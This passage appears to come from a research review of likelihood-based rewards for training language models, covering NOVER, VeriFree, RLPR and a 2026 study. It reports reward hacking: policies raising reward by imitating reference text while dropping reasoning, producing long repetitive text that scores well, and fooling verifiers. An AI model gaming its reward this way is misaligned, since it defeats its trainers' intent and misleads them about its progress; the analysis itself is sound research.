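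The policy also supplies the probabilities. *NOVER* rejects the objection that this makes the model "both athlete and referee", arguing that the reference is fixed and objective. This addresses the worry that the policy could declare its own work correct, but the policy can still raise its reward by learning to predict text that resembles the references, whatever reasoning comes before it. Kwiatkowski and colleagues' long-answer runs ended in this way, with higher rewards and almost no reasoning. If the purpose was to teach reasoning, this is close to reward hacking, even though the model got better at predicting the references.

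A likelihood reward can fail badly when it is not based on a reference answer. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) describes a policy that received a bonus for responses that were probable under a fixed copy of the original model, provided they passed a check on the instructions. The average log-likelihood rose from −1.50 to −0.68, while the rating for response quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. The policy had learned to write long, repetitive text, which is easy to predict. VeriFree and RLPR do not have this particular loophole because they score the reference's text, which the policy cannot change.

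The best evidence that the reward tracks correctness on short answers comes from Zhou and colleagues' run with the 8-billion-parameter model. The probability the model gave to reference answers rose during training along with its accuracy on MMLU-Pro, with a correlation of 0.82. Because both rose, the correlation would not reveal a small or late divergence. It does show that the reward did not climb while accuracy collapsed, as happened with the verifiers that policies learned to fool.
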